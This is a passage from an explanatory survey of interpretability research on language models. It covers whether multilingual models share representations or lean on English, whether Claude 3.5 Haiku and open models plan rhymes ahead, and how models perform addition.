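Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, drew the stronger conclusion that models make key decisions in a space shaped by English. They had four open models write whole sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, and used the logit lens to check whether the English equivalent of each word appeared inside the model. For Mandarin, the English equivalent appeared for 71% of words in Gemma 2 27B, 69% in Mixtral 8x22B, 55% in Llama 3.1 70B and 41% in Aya 23 35B, a model trained on 23 languages. Nouns and verbs often appeared in English first. When Llama wrote a French sentence about a boat on a lake, for example, "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared in English, but the English equivalents of "du"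 and "le" did not.

These figures depend on the logit lens, so they leave Wendler and colleagues' interpretation open. Schut and colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment. They used example sentences in one language at a time to compute steering vectors, which push a sentence towards a topic such as animals. Vectors from English examples worked better than vectors from examples in the language the model was writing in. This is hard to explain if the middle layers treat all languages alike. But a model trained mostly on English may represent English sentences more cleanly, in which case English examples would give a better estimate of a direction that all the languages share.

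The results of the third experiment fit quite well with a representation shared across languages. The researchers mixed the vectors for "the capital of Canada" and the same phrase in another language. The models still named the capital about as accurately as before, although they tended to answer in English.

In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of each of two models, Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B. For each grammatical concept, such as plural number or past tense, and for each of up to 23 languages, they trained a simple classifier to detect the concept and found the 32 features that affected the classifier most. Up to 50% of these features were shared across languages. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that have grammatical gender.

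When the researchers ablated the features that mattered in at least two languages, the average accuracy of the classifiers for Llama fell to 61%, which they describe as near chance. Ablating only the most widely shared quarter of those features lowered it almost as far, to 64%. Changing one shared feature while the model translated a sentence could change the tense, number or gender of the translation, usually without affecting the other two. One feature was not always enough, and the researchers had to tune the strength of the change for each concept and language.

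Features shared across languages were about as common in Llama, whose training text was over 90% English, as in Aya. Sharing may be less common than measured with the autoencoders, because Brinkmann and colleagues trained them mainly on English text. In Sonnet's dictionaries, a concept usually had to be common in the training text to get its own feature. A feature specific to Turkish could likewise be missing from a dictionary trained mostly on English, even if the model has it.

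The studies conflict less than their titles suggest because they measured different things. The logit lens shows which output words a vector is close to, while an autoencoder shows whether the same directions are active in different languages. A direction could be active in all of those languages and still be closest to an English word.

### The opposite of "small"

Templeton and colleagues reported that many of Claude 3 Sonnet's features respond to the same concept in several languages. The Golden Gate Bridge feature ranked first among features when they tested Wikipedia text in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek. By contrast, the one-layer model's Arabic feature responds to Arabic script, whatever the text is about. A famous proper name is an easy case, though, and the test doesn't show that Sonnet uses the feature to answer questions in these languages.

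Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers when asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Each prompt ended with an opening quotation mark so that the next token would be the answer. The three attribution graphs were very similar. Early features on the word "small", "petit" or "小" represent its meaning as a size. On the last token, features in the middle layers represent the request for an opposite. In all three languages, these together activate a group of features labelled "say large". (The request for an opposite acts partly by changing where attention heads attend, which these graphs can't explain.) Other features track the language, for example by responding to an opening quotation mark in French text. They activate features for "large" in that language, so Haiku answers in the language of the question.

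On this account, the computation has three parts: an operation (find the opposite), an operand (small) and a language. If the parts are separate, it should be possible to change one without changing the other two. Lindsey and colleagues tried this with each part.

To change the operation from antonym to synonym, Anthropic's researchers suppressed the "opposite" features in each of the three original prompts and activated synonym features taken from an English prompt that asked for a synonym of "small". Haiku then gave a synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt. The "say large" features weakened, while the features earlier in the chain did not change. The synonym and "opposite" features have opposite effects, but they are not opposite directions in the model. The patterns they respond to are all positively correlated, perhaps because both kinds of request ask for a word related to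 another word.

To change the operand, Anthropic's researchers replaced the "small" features with features for heat, taken from an English prompt about the word "hot". Haiku answered with the opposite of "hot" in each language. To change the language, they replaced the early features that detect the language of the text, and Haiku gave the same answer in a different language.

The synonym features had to be set to 6 times their activity in their original prompt, and they began to change the answer at about 4 times. As in many of the earlier interventions, these levels are far outside the normal range. But the threshold was fairly consistent across the three languages. There would be no reason to expect that consistency if French and Chinese had their own mechanisms for synonyms and the English features affected them only by accident.

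Lindsey and colleagues also counted 27 features in the parts of the graph they had labelled multilingual. Of these, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three graphs after pruning. A feature can therefore be active in every language but matter to the answer in only some of them. The researchers had chosen these parts of the graph because they looked multilingual, so 20 out of 27 is a poor estimate of the share of Haiku's features that are multilingual overall.

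### Measuring the overlap

To get beyond a few prompts, Lindsey and colleagues took paragraphs on a wide range of topics and had Claude translate them into French and Chinese. At each layer, they recorded which features were active anywhere in a paragraph and which were active anywhere in its translation. They then calculated

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\text{features active in both texts}}{\text{features active in either text}}$$

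Suppose that 100 features are active at one layer on an English paragraph and 90 on its French translation, and that 38 of them are the same. Then 100 + 90 − 38 = 152 features are active on at least one of the texts, and the overlap is 38/152, or 25%. Some features are active on almost any text, so the researchers used unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages as a baseline. If an unrelated French paragraph also has 90 active features but shares only 10 with the English one, the overlap is 10/180, or about 6%. The difference between 25% and 6% is due to what the English paragraph and its translation have in common.

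This measure gives lower numbers than one might expect. The French text shares 42% of its active features with the English text, but their overlap by this measure is only 25%. Brinkmann and colleagues used the same ratio, so a 50% overlap between two languages with 32 features each means they share about 21 features.

In Haiku, the overlap was low in the first and last layers and highest in the middle. This makes sense because the early layers piece together words from the tokens of a particular language, and the last layers choose tokens in a particular language. The baseline doesn't correct for similar spelling. A translation often keeps names and numbers unchanged, and English and French share many similar words, so some features may be active in both texts because of their spelling. This is less of a problem for English and Chinese.

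Haiku also had more overlap than a smaller model, and the increase was especially large for English–Chinese and French–Chinese, which don't share an alphabet. In their discussion, Lindsey and colleagues don't quantify the difference or identify the smaller model, which may be 18L, the research model from Ameisen and colleagues. *Seven Mental · 心智七篇*, a third-party summary of the research, puts Haiku's sharing at more than twice that of smaller models, but a ratio alone can't distinguish a rise from 5% to 10% from a rise from 25% to 50%.

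Lindsey and colleagues write that multilingual features represent "an increasing fraction of model representations with scale". Their comparison gives some reason to suspect that sharing grows with size, but two models are too few to establish it. A larger model may also have been trained on more French and Chinese text, or have more layers in which to build abstract features. If the smaller model was 18L, differences in post-training and between the two transcoders could also matter. A proper test would need several models that differ only in size, trained on the same text and studied with transcoders of similar quality.

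### English as the default output

Haiku's shared features don't affect all languages equally. The "say large" features often have a stronger direct effect on the English words "large" and "big" than on their equivalents in other languages. Answers in other languages depend more on additional features that promote a word in one language.

The model reaches the English answer more indirectly. The features that respond to an English opening quotation mark have only a weak and mixed direct effect on "say large" in English. They mainly suppress other features that would have pushed the answer away from English. One of these makes "large" more likely in Romance languages such as French and less likely in English, so suppressing it makes the English word more likely.

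Some invented numbers show how this works:

| Contribution to the score | English "large" | French "grand" |
|---|---|---|
| Shared "say large" features | +3 | +2 |
| Features for "large" in Romance languages | −1 | +2 |
| Total on a French prompt | 2 | 4 |
| Total on an English prompt, where the Romance features are off | 3 | 2 |

With only the shared features, the English word outscores the French word 3 to 2. The model therefore outputs the English word unless something else raises the French word's score or lowers the English word's. Lindsey and colleagues call English the default output in this sense.

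This could also explain the logit lens results for Llama 2. If the shared features become active before the features for a particular language, the English word will score higher than the French one in some layers, even when the model is going to answer in French. The model doesn't have to produce the English word first and translate it. Nobody has published a logit lens test for Haiku, so this explanation combines results from two different models.

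### Training a model without English

Models might have a shared representation only because they learn English first and attach other languages to it. If so, a model that has never seen English should be organised differently. Nobody outside Anthropic can retrain Haiku on other languages to test this, but researchers can train small models from scratch.

Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) applied Anthropic's method to multilingual models in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*. They trained 12-layer models with about 178 million parameters on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up 90%, 70%, 50% or 20% of the training text, and the other languages shared the rest equally. They trained another model on equal amounts of the other four languages and no English. They also trained 4-layer models on translated children's stories and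 a transcoder for the open model Llama 3.2 1B for comparison.

They measured how evenly each feature is spread over the languages. If $p_l$ is the share of a feature's active text samples that are in language $l$, the score for five languages is

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log 5}\sum_{l=1}^{5} p_l\log p_l$$

A feature scores 0 if it is active in only one language, log 2 / log 5 (about 0.43) if it is equally active in only two, and 1 if it is equally active in all five. The researchers averaged these scores at each layer, giving more weight to features active more often.

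In all the 12-layer models, the average rose in the middle layers and fell again towards the output. This included the model without English, where it peaked at layers 5 and 6. Llama 3.2 1B showed the same pattern, but in the 4-layer models the scores were similar at every layer. Harrasse and colleagues infer that a model needs a minimum size to show this pattern. Depth could equally explain the difference, since four layers leave little room for a separate middle stage, and so could the much simpler text these models learned from.

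A model therefore doesn't need English to develop shared features in its middle layers. But as the share of English in the training data rose, the overlap between English features and those of the other languages grew from 77% to 84%. The researchers conclude that English acts partly as a point on which the other languages converge.

Near the output, each language had a few features that were active on 50–100% of its tokens. The dominant language in the training text had fewer of these features, both in the small models and in Llama. This fits the view that English is a default and needs less explicit support. When the researchers switched off one language's features and added another's, words in the second language became much more likely, but getting exactly the right word usually took further changes. As in Haiku, they also found early features that signal the output language after a quotation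 mark, but they did not find them consistently in other kinds of prompt. Part of Haiku's circuit may therefore be specific to how the question about "small" was written.

The same models help explain why performance differs between languages even when the middle layers are shared. The tokeniser often split Arabic words into many small tokens, although the researchers had given it equal amounts of each language. Up to layer 3, the models mostly put these words back together. When the researchers trained a model further on Arabic, Chinese or German, the features that changed most were in the last layers.

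These experiments are also limited, because the models are far smaller than Haiku, the transcoders processed only 16 tokens at a time, and the researchers stopped training the transcoders once they explained more than about 70% of the variance. But the models and transcoders are public, so other researchers can check the results.

### Does Claude think in English?

The Haiku swaps are weaker evidence against an English middle stage than they appear, because the synonym and heat features both came from English prompts. If Haiku converted every question into English, features from an English prompt would work just as well on French and Chinese prompts. Lindsey and colleagues could have separated the two explanations by testing whether features from a French prompt worked as well on the English and Chinese prompts, but they don't report this test. They also don't repeat Schut and colleagues'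 comparison of steering vectors from different languages.

In Haiku's attribution graph for the French prompt, the shared features lead to the French answer with the help of French language features, without first going through a feature for the English word. A shared middle stage can also develop when there is no English to translate into, as it did in the small model trained without English. Neither result rules out an English bias in the meaning of Haiku's shared features, which might, for example, separate "small" from "short" where English does.

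The results from Haiku therefore revise but do not overturn the finding that models trained mostly on English lean towards it in their middle layers. Haiku does favour English, most clearly in how its shared features connect to the output words. This is close to what Wendler and colleagues proposed for Llama 2, and it adds a mechanism for the bias. It counts against the stronger claim that a model settles on English words and then translates them, at least for the simple prompts that Lindsey and colleagues traced. Schut and colleagues' results for longer sentences in other models still stand. The language-specific units found in very small models also have counterparts in Haiku, mostly in its first and last layers.

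## Planning the rhyme before writing the line

A language model writes one token at a time, so it could improvise its rhymes. It would write most of a couplet's second line without regard to the ending, then pick a last word that rhymes and makes sense, but by then there might be no such word. The model could instead plan the rhyme by choosing the last word before starting the line and writing towards it. Both methods can produce a good couplet, so, as with Dallas and Austin, researchers have to look inside the model to find out which one it uses.

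### What counts as planning

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, propose a testable definition of planning. A model plans if its internal representation of a later word or concept causes it to produce that word more than one token later (forward planning) and to write words in between that prepare for it (backward planning). In a couplet, a representation of "rabbit" that is present before the second line begins counts as planning if it makes the line end in "rabbit" and also changes the words that lead there.

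The backward condition excludes cases where a model only has an answer ready early. When a model reads "The capital of Texas", it may already represent Austin, and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two words later. But the model would write the word in between, "is", whatever the capital was.

The definition also requires more than being able to predict a future word from the model's activity. If a model is writing the sequence 0, 2, 4, 6, a classifier could probably predict several later numbers from the model's current activity, although the task requires no planning.

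### Future words in small models

Even in ordinary text, a model's internal state contains some information about later words. *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of this information is present in GPT-J-6B, an open model with 6 billion parameters. After "Madison Square Garden is located in", GPT-J continues with "New York City". The researchers copied the residual stream vector from "in" into an unrelated prompt, supplied "New" as the next word, and checked whether GPT-J continued with "York". For each layer, they trained an artificial prompt of ten vectors to bring out as much of this information as possible.

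At the best layer, near the middle of the model, this recovered the later token more than 48% of the time, compared with 20.1% for a baseline that only counts which tokens tend to follow each other. Accuracy was 26% when GPT-J's confidence in its next token was below 30%, and 95% when it was above 90%. So a single vector can contain a good deal of information about what comes after the next token. But Pal and colleagues didn't test whether "York" had any influence on "New", so this isn't evidence of backward planning.

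In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) asked why a model's activations at one token contain information about later tokens. One possible explanation, which they call pre-caching, is that the model computes something at one token only because it will be useful later. The other, which they call breadcrumbs, is that the features that best predict the next token also happen to help with later ones.

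They distinguished between these explanations by changing how models learn. In normal training, an error at one token adjusts the model's computation at that token and at all earlier ones. In myopic training, they blocked the adjustments at earlier tokens, so each computation was trained to improve only the prediction at its own position. If normal training gives much better predictions than myopic training, pre-caching must be helping the model predict.

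To confirm that a transformer can learn to pre-cache, they invented a task that demands it. At each position $n$ the model receives a random number $x_n$ and a random switch $z_n$, which is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. It has to output

$$y_n = z_n\sum_{i=1}^{10}\sin(10\,x_{n-i}) + (1-z_n)\,x_n$$

When the switch is 0, the model only has to repeat the current number. When it is 1, the model needs the sines of the previous ten numbers. A two-layer transformer has difficulty computing all ten at once, but it can easily compute one sine at each position and add them up later. With $p = 1$, normal training reached an error of 0.0074, while myopic training reached 1.26, no better than always answering zero. Even with $p = 0.01$, when a given sine has about a 90% chance of never being needed, normal training had a far lower error (0.096) than myopic training (1.10).

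On real text, Wu and colleagues found much less pre-caching in small models such as GPT-2. They concluded that models of this size don't prepare information for later tokens to a significant extent. Pre-caching grew with model size and was no longer negligible in the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model.

The Haiku result tests this small-model finding, but the two measure slightly different things. The myopia experiment averages over ordinary text, where rhyming couplets are rare, so a model could plan its rhymes without much effect on the average. The definitions also differ. A representation of "rabbit" that helps a model choose the next word of the line is useful immediately, so Wu and colleagues could count it as a breadcrumb, while Hanna and Ameisen would count it as part of a plan. A model trained on poems by people who planned their rhymes could learn such a representation even under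 myopic training, because guessing the rhyme helps predict the words before it.

Transformers can also learn to look ahead in games. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) found that the chess network Leela represents its own best future moves and depends on those representations in some positions.

### "Grab it" and "rabbit"

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". When Haiku took its most likely token at each step, it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected Haiku to improvise, with features for the sound of "grab it" and the meaning of the lines combining just before the last word to promote "rabbit".

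When the researchers traced the attribution graph back from "rabbit", however, they found an important part of it on the newline token, before Haiku had written any of the second line. Features active on "it" activated features for words that rhyme with "it", which in turn activated features for possible endings, including "rabbit" and "habit". At the end of the second line, the "rabbit" features activated others that promote the word as output. The full graph also contained features for parts of the ending, such as the "ab" sound that "rabbit" shares with "grab".

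The researchers then steered Haiku at one token at a time. At each position they suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features, added a "green" feature from a different poem, and measured the probability of a different last word. Only steering at the newline had an effect. Suppression could not have worked elsewhere, because the planned-word features are active only on the newline. But the "green" feature could in principle have worked at any position, and if it simply made Haiku say "green" next, it should have worked best right before the last word.

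To test for backward planning, the researchers made a second graph for the word "like", three words before "rabbit". In this graph, the same "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which are active before phrases such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Haiku replaced "like" with a transition that suited "habit". One resulting line was "His hunger was a powerful habit". Here the planned word affects the line's grammar as well as its ending.

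In the broadest test, the researchers injected either "rabbit" or "green" at the planning site in a random sample of 25 poems. Haiku ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases, and the line usually led sensibly to that word. After a first line about boxes of books, it wrote "Shelves lined with stories, vibrant and green". After one about moonlight, it wrote about the path of "a lone white rabbit". One of the published examples ends in "hare" rather than "rabbit", which suggests that the feature represents the animal at least as much as the word.

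Lindsey and colleagues found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they investigated. They suggest that their transcoder may lack features for some planned words, or that Haiku may not always plan. The first explanation is plausible because dictionaries often lack features for rare concepts, as with the London boroughs missing from Sonnet's dictionary. But the study doesn't rule out the second, so we can't say that Haiku plans most of its rhymes.

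### Where open models keep the rhyme

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* got its rhyme result from one closed model, and *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) says the result remains "a single-lab observation" until someone reproduces it on other models. Several groups have now tried to reproduce it, and their results depend heavily on which token they changed.

Changing how a model represents the last word of the first line doesn't show whether it plans its rhymes. If researchers make "grab it" look like "fright" inside the model, the second line will end in something like "night" even if the model uses the first line's ending only when it reaches the end of the second. Changing the model's activity at the newline is a better test. The newline has no sound of its own, so if the change alters the rhyme, the model must have moved information about the rhyme there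 and must use it later.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared the two positions in 14 open models from three families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They first trained simple classifiers to predict a couplet's last word from the model's activity. In ordinary text, a classifier looking eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. In couplets, where the rhyme came about eight tokens after the newline on average, classifiers did much better. Those trained on the newline beat those trained on the first word of the second line, and this advantage grew with model size in all three families. In Gemma 3, it rose from 11 percentage points with 1 billion parameters to 38 with 27 billion.

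Then they tested whether the models use this information. They ran a model on two first lines that differ only in the last word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". They copied the activity at one token from the "fear" run into the "fright" run and checked whether the second line now rhymed with "fear". When this worked, the model wrote endings like "and hoped that someone would appear". The table shows how often the rhyme switched when they copied the activity at every layer:

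| Model | Changed at the last word | Changed at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama 3 1B | 59% | 2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma 3 27B used the newline to any meaningful extent, and none of the other 13 models exceeded 7%. In Gemma 3 27B, changing the last word switched the rhyme in the early layers but stopped working around layer 30, just as changing the newline began to work. Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 carry most of the information from the last word to the newline. Changing only what these heads passed switched the rhyme in 57% of cases, close to the 63% that Ma and Rui got from the best single layer. Each percentage comes from only five pairs of lines with 20 completions each, but the gap between Gemma 3 27B and the other models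 is far too large for the small sample to explain.

Classifiers can read information about the rhyme at the newline in Llama 3 70B, but the model makes almost no use of it, so the classifier results alone would be misleading. Ma and Rui suggest that the newline may attend to the word before it and pick up its sound, without any later computation depending on that information.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, found a similar split with a different method. In 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, they subtracted the average activity on lines with one rhyme from the average activity on lines with another. Adding the difference at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model. Adding it at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 2 9B, an older model that Ma and Rui didn't test.

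In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) reports the most thorough unsuccessful search for a plan at the newline. He studied four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, using public cross-layer transcoders, and repeated the Haiku experiment of steering at one token after another. In prompts that stopped just before the rhyming word, steering worked at or next to the final token and never at a newline. He also found that random features have their strongest effect at the final token, because they act almost directly on the next word, so a single effective position is weak evidence of planning. The Haiku result is notable because steering worked several words before the word it changed.

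Jacopin next stopped the prompt at the newline, so that the model had to write the whole last line, and sampled 8,640 lines. In Gemma 2 2B, injecting "around" at the newline made it the first word of the line in 703 of 720 cases but didn't change the rhyme. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which still ends in the poem's original rhyme. Haiku, by contrast, put the injected word "green" at the end of the line.

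Jacopin may have missed the features that hold a plan, because he had to search for features that promote rhyming words, whereas Lindsey and colleagues traced theirs from a particular completion. He therefore ran a further test on Gemma 2 2B, similar to Ma and Rui's, that didn't use a transcoder. Copying all the activity at the newline from a poem with a different rhyme produced that rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the change. The experiment could have detected a rate as low as about 1.4%, so if Gemma 2 2B stores a plan at the newline, it almost never uses it.

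Jacopin suggests that the boundary may lie between 2.6 billion parameters and the undisclosed size of Haiku. But size alone can't explain the results of the other studies, in which Gemma 2 uses the newline at 9 billion parameters and Llama 3 doesn't at 70 billion. Tokenization can't fully explain them either. Gemma treats the comma and the newline as two tokens, while Qwen and Llama combine them, but the smaller Gemma 3 models also split them and don't use the newline. Nobody has yet identified what makes the two Gemma models different.

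### Do open models write towards the rhyme?

A model could also plan from somewhere other than the newline. The definition requires only that the planned word change the words before it, and the evidence for this in open models is mixed.

Maar and colleagues tested this by deleting the first line of a couplet and the last word of the second, then asking the same model to fill in the missing word. If the second line had been written towards a rhyme, it should lead to that rhyme even when the model can't see the first line. All 23 models filled in a word that fit the original rhyme more often than chance would predict. Steering also changed the words leading up to the rhyme. Without steering, Gemma 2 9B continued a line that began "Soaring above" with "where true joy will sing". When the researchers steered the model towards words like "night", it continued the line with "bathed in a golden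 light".

They conclude that planning is universal and begins in models with only 1 billion parameters. This conclusion is probably too strong. They estimate chance from how often the model produces the other rhymes in the experiment, which doesn't correct for subject matter. For example, after the first line "He stubbed his toe, a striking pain", a second line on the same subject might suggest the word "pain" even if the model had never prepared for a rhyme. The steering vectors could also carry some of this subject matter, since they come from the same kind of lines. The effect was weaker in smaller models. In the examples they traced in Gemma 2 9B, the heads that carry the rhyme forward mostly mattered near the end of the line.

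Hanna and Ameisen got a more negative result from Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Their study isn't fully independent of Anthropic, because Ameisen works there and Hanna did the research on an Anthropic fellowship. In the larger models, their graphs mostly show the rhyme appearing only near the end of the second line. There, features for "near the end of a line" direct attention to the end of the first line, and features for that line's final sound are copied forward. This is much closer to improvising the rhyme than to planning it, as Haiku did with "rabbit".

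They then suppressed the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and added those for another. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is respectable given that the largest model rhymed correctly only about 60% of the time without steering. So these models plan forward. To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from both the original line and the steered line, then had the model complete each one while still steering towards the new rhyme. The model reached that rhyme about equally often from either line, so the different words in the steered line hadn't made it any easier to reach.

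The two studies may have reached different results partly because their tests differ in sensitivity. Maar and colleagues could detect a slight tendency across many lines. Hanna and Ameisen left the steering on, and a strong push towards the rhyme could hide a small contribution from the words before it. Neither result suggests that a typical open model arranges a whole line around its last word.

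The evidence that these models plan one or two words ahead is better. Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To choose correctly between "a" and "an", a model has to anticipate the noun that follows, "accountant". The smallest models always chose "a". Only the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. In its graph, features for "accountant" activate features that promote "an", and switching off the "accountant" features made "an" less likely.

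The model might treat "an accountant" as a single word because the phrase is so common. The researchers therefore also used small sums in which the answer determines the verb, as in "Now there is 1 dog", where this explanation is less plausible. Models below 14 billion parameters could work out the answer but still wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog". But multiplying the planned-word features by 5 improved the choice of "an" in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, so part of the mechanism already exists in them.

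The largest Qwen3 models also had features for a specific coming word in some of their couplets, such as "night" just before the phrase "in the night". When the researchers added such features to simple children's stories, larger models more often built a suitable phrase around the word. The features appeared in a small minority of couplets, but they look like an early form of what Lindsey and colleagues found in Haiku.

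### How strong is the case for Haiku?

Injecting "green" shows that Haiku can write towards a word someone else has chosen, but not that it normally chooses a word itself and writes towards it. The 70% success rate measures only how well injection works, and Jacopin points out that Lindsey and colleagues don't report how strongly they steered. As with their other interventions, the change may have been well outside the normal range.

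The suppression experiments give better evidence on this question, because they act on features that Haiku had activated by itself. When the "rabbit" feature was suppressed, Haiku wrote a different line. To measure how much Haiku relies on such features in general, researchers would need to set them to zero in a large random sample of poems, without adding anything, and count how often the earlier words change. Lindsey and colleagues don't report this. Ma and Rui's experiment on Gemma 3 27B is stronger in one respect, because the activity they copied came from the model's own normal runs. Their experiment still doesn't show whether the model uses the newline in the same way without intervention.

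A separate question is whether Haiku's features represent a plan or only a reminder of the sound to match. Ma and Rui's test can't distinguish the two, because a stored "-ear" sound would be enough to switch the rhyme. The Haiku experiments can, at least in the cases they cover. The graph has separate features for the sound and for the candidate words. Haiku also ended the second line with "green" in two published examples whose first lines ended with "light" and "delight", which don't rhyme with it. And its choice of "like" depended on which word it was heading for. A reminder to rhyme with "it" wouldn't explain that choice, since "rabbit" and "habit" both rhyme and the sound alone wouldn't favour a comparison over any other construction.

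Haiku therefore meets both conditions of the definition in at least some couplets, so at least one language model does more than improvise. This limits where the small-model finding applies but doesn't overturn it, because Wu and colleagues didn't claim that all language models only improvise. They found little preparation in models the size of GPT-2 and more in larger ones, and Jacopin's results suggest that the smallest open models leave the rhyme until the end.

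Size is probably not the only reason for the difference. Maar and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models scored higher on their planning measures than the base versions of the same models, and Haiku had been through post-training while GPT-2 and Pythia had not. Hanna and Ameisen suggest one possible reason. During pretraining, a model always sees the correct previous words, so it never has to finish a line that it has set up badly. During reinforcement learning, it has to continue its own text, which may train it to plan ahead. Testing this would require comparing the same model before and after post-training, with a transcoder for each version, and only Anthropic could do that for Haiku.

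## Arithmetic, counting and recognising known names

Researchers had found little planning in small models before they found it in Haiku. But they already had several detailed explanations of how small models do arithmetic, and these didn't fully agree.

### Adding numbers by rotating them

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. This works like adding hours on a clock, where three hours after 11 o'clock is 2 o'clock, except that the count returns to 0 after 112. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. At first it memorised those and failed on the rest. It got nearly all the others right only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delayed improvement known as grokking.

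The researchers then worked out what the network had learned. It turns each number $a$ into an angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, and stores the angle's cosine and sine. To add two numbers whose angles are $\alpha$ and $\beta$, it uses standard trigonometric identities, such as

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\,\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\,\sin\beta$$

It then gives every possible answer $c$ a score based on $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which is largest when $c$ is correct.

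A single value of $k$ would separate the answers poorly. With $k = 1$, an answer that is off by one scores 0.998, against 1 for the correct answer. The network mainly used five values: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the correct answer would score 5 and an answer off by one would score about −2. The evidence for this explanation is unusually strong. Removing any of these frequencies from the output significantly increased the network's prediction error, while removing everything else reduced it by 70%.

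Later researchers called this the "Clock" algorithm. It suits a task in which the numbers go round in a circle, but not every network trained on that task uses it. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes another, the "Pizza" algorithm, as well as small transformers that add long numbers by handling the digits in parallel. None of these networks learned from ordinary text, so they don't show how a language model adds.

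### Rules of thumb or a helix

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how four open language models, including Llama 3 8B and 70B, do arithmetic. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics", many simple rules that each make some answers more likely, rather than a general procedure or memorised answers. One neuron in Llama 3 8B, for example, is active on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it promotes the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond when one of the numbers in the problem is even, or when the result leaves a particular remainder after division by a given number. On "226 − 68 =", several such rules each raise the score for 158 a little, and together they make it the top answer.

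About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for Llama 3 8B to do most of its arithmetic. The researchers could match 91% of these neurons to at least one type of heuristic, but they had defined the types by looking at the neurons' activity, so the figure partly reflects how well they chose their categories. The ablations are better evidence. When the researchers removed all the neurons for one heuristic, accuracy on the problems it applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and by less on other problems. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 neurons per layer whose heuristics applied to a given problem brought accuracy close to zero.

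Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached a different conclusion from three similar models: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They found that the models represent a number $a$ using a line and four circles:

$$\Big[\,a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\ \text{ for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100\,\Big]$$

A line combined with a circle makes a helix, so the paper calls this representation a generalised helix. It argues that the models add by rotating these circles, as in the Clock algorithm. On the circle with period 10, for example, 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. The angles add up to 540°, the same position as 180°, where all numbers ending in 5 are.

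To test whether the models use the helix, they replaced the residual stream vector for the first number with its helix approximation. In GPT-J, this restored most of the real vector's effect on the correct answer's score (7.21 out of 8.34). A general statistical summary with the same number of dimensions restored less (6.13). They also located the layers that build a helix for the sum and those that turn it into an answer. But they couldn't find the step in which GPT-J multiplies the sines and cosines, so the evidence that it uses the Clock algorithm is incomplete. The helix for the sum had less influence in Llama 3.1 8B, the most accurate of the three models.

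The two accounts can be partly reconciled, because a neuron can implement a heuristic by reading from a helix. Suppose a neuron computes $\cos(2\pi(s-5)/10)$ for a sum $s$ and is active only when the result is above 0.9. Sums ending in 5 give 1, while sums ending in 4 or 6 give about 0.81, so the neuron detects sums that end in 5. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe how the numbers are stored, while Nikankin and colleagues describe what the neurons do with them. The two groups still disagree about whether the whole process amounts to one algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues consider circular features only part of a more complex mechanism.

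### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues traced how Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=". The task was small enough that they could run all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plot where each feature was active, rather than guess its meaning from examples. A feature that responds to a particular sum appears as a diagonal line, and one that responds to last digits appears as a grid.

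In the graph, Haiku splits 36 + 59 into parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer, another finds the last digit, and a third has intermediate precision. In the first path, features for adding something near 57 activate a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92. In the second, features for numbers ending in 6 and numbers ending in 9 together activate a "lookup" feature for 6 + 9, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The only number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95, and Haiku gives that answer.

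Haiku needs something like the lookup feature for a mathematical reason. Before its threshold, a feature's input is a sum of contributions from the two numbers, which we can write as $g(a) + h(b)$. Suppose one feature could detect every pair that adds up to 5, so that it was active on 1 + 4 and on 2 + 3. Rearranging the terms gives
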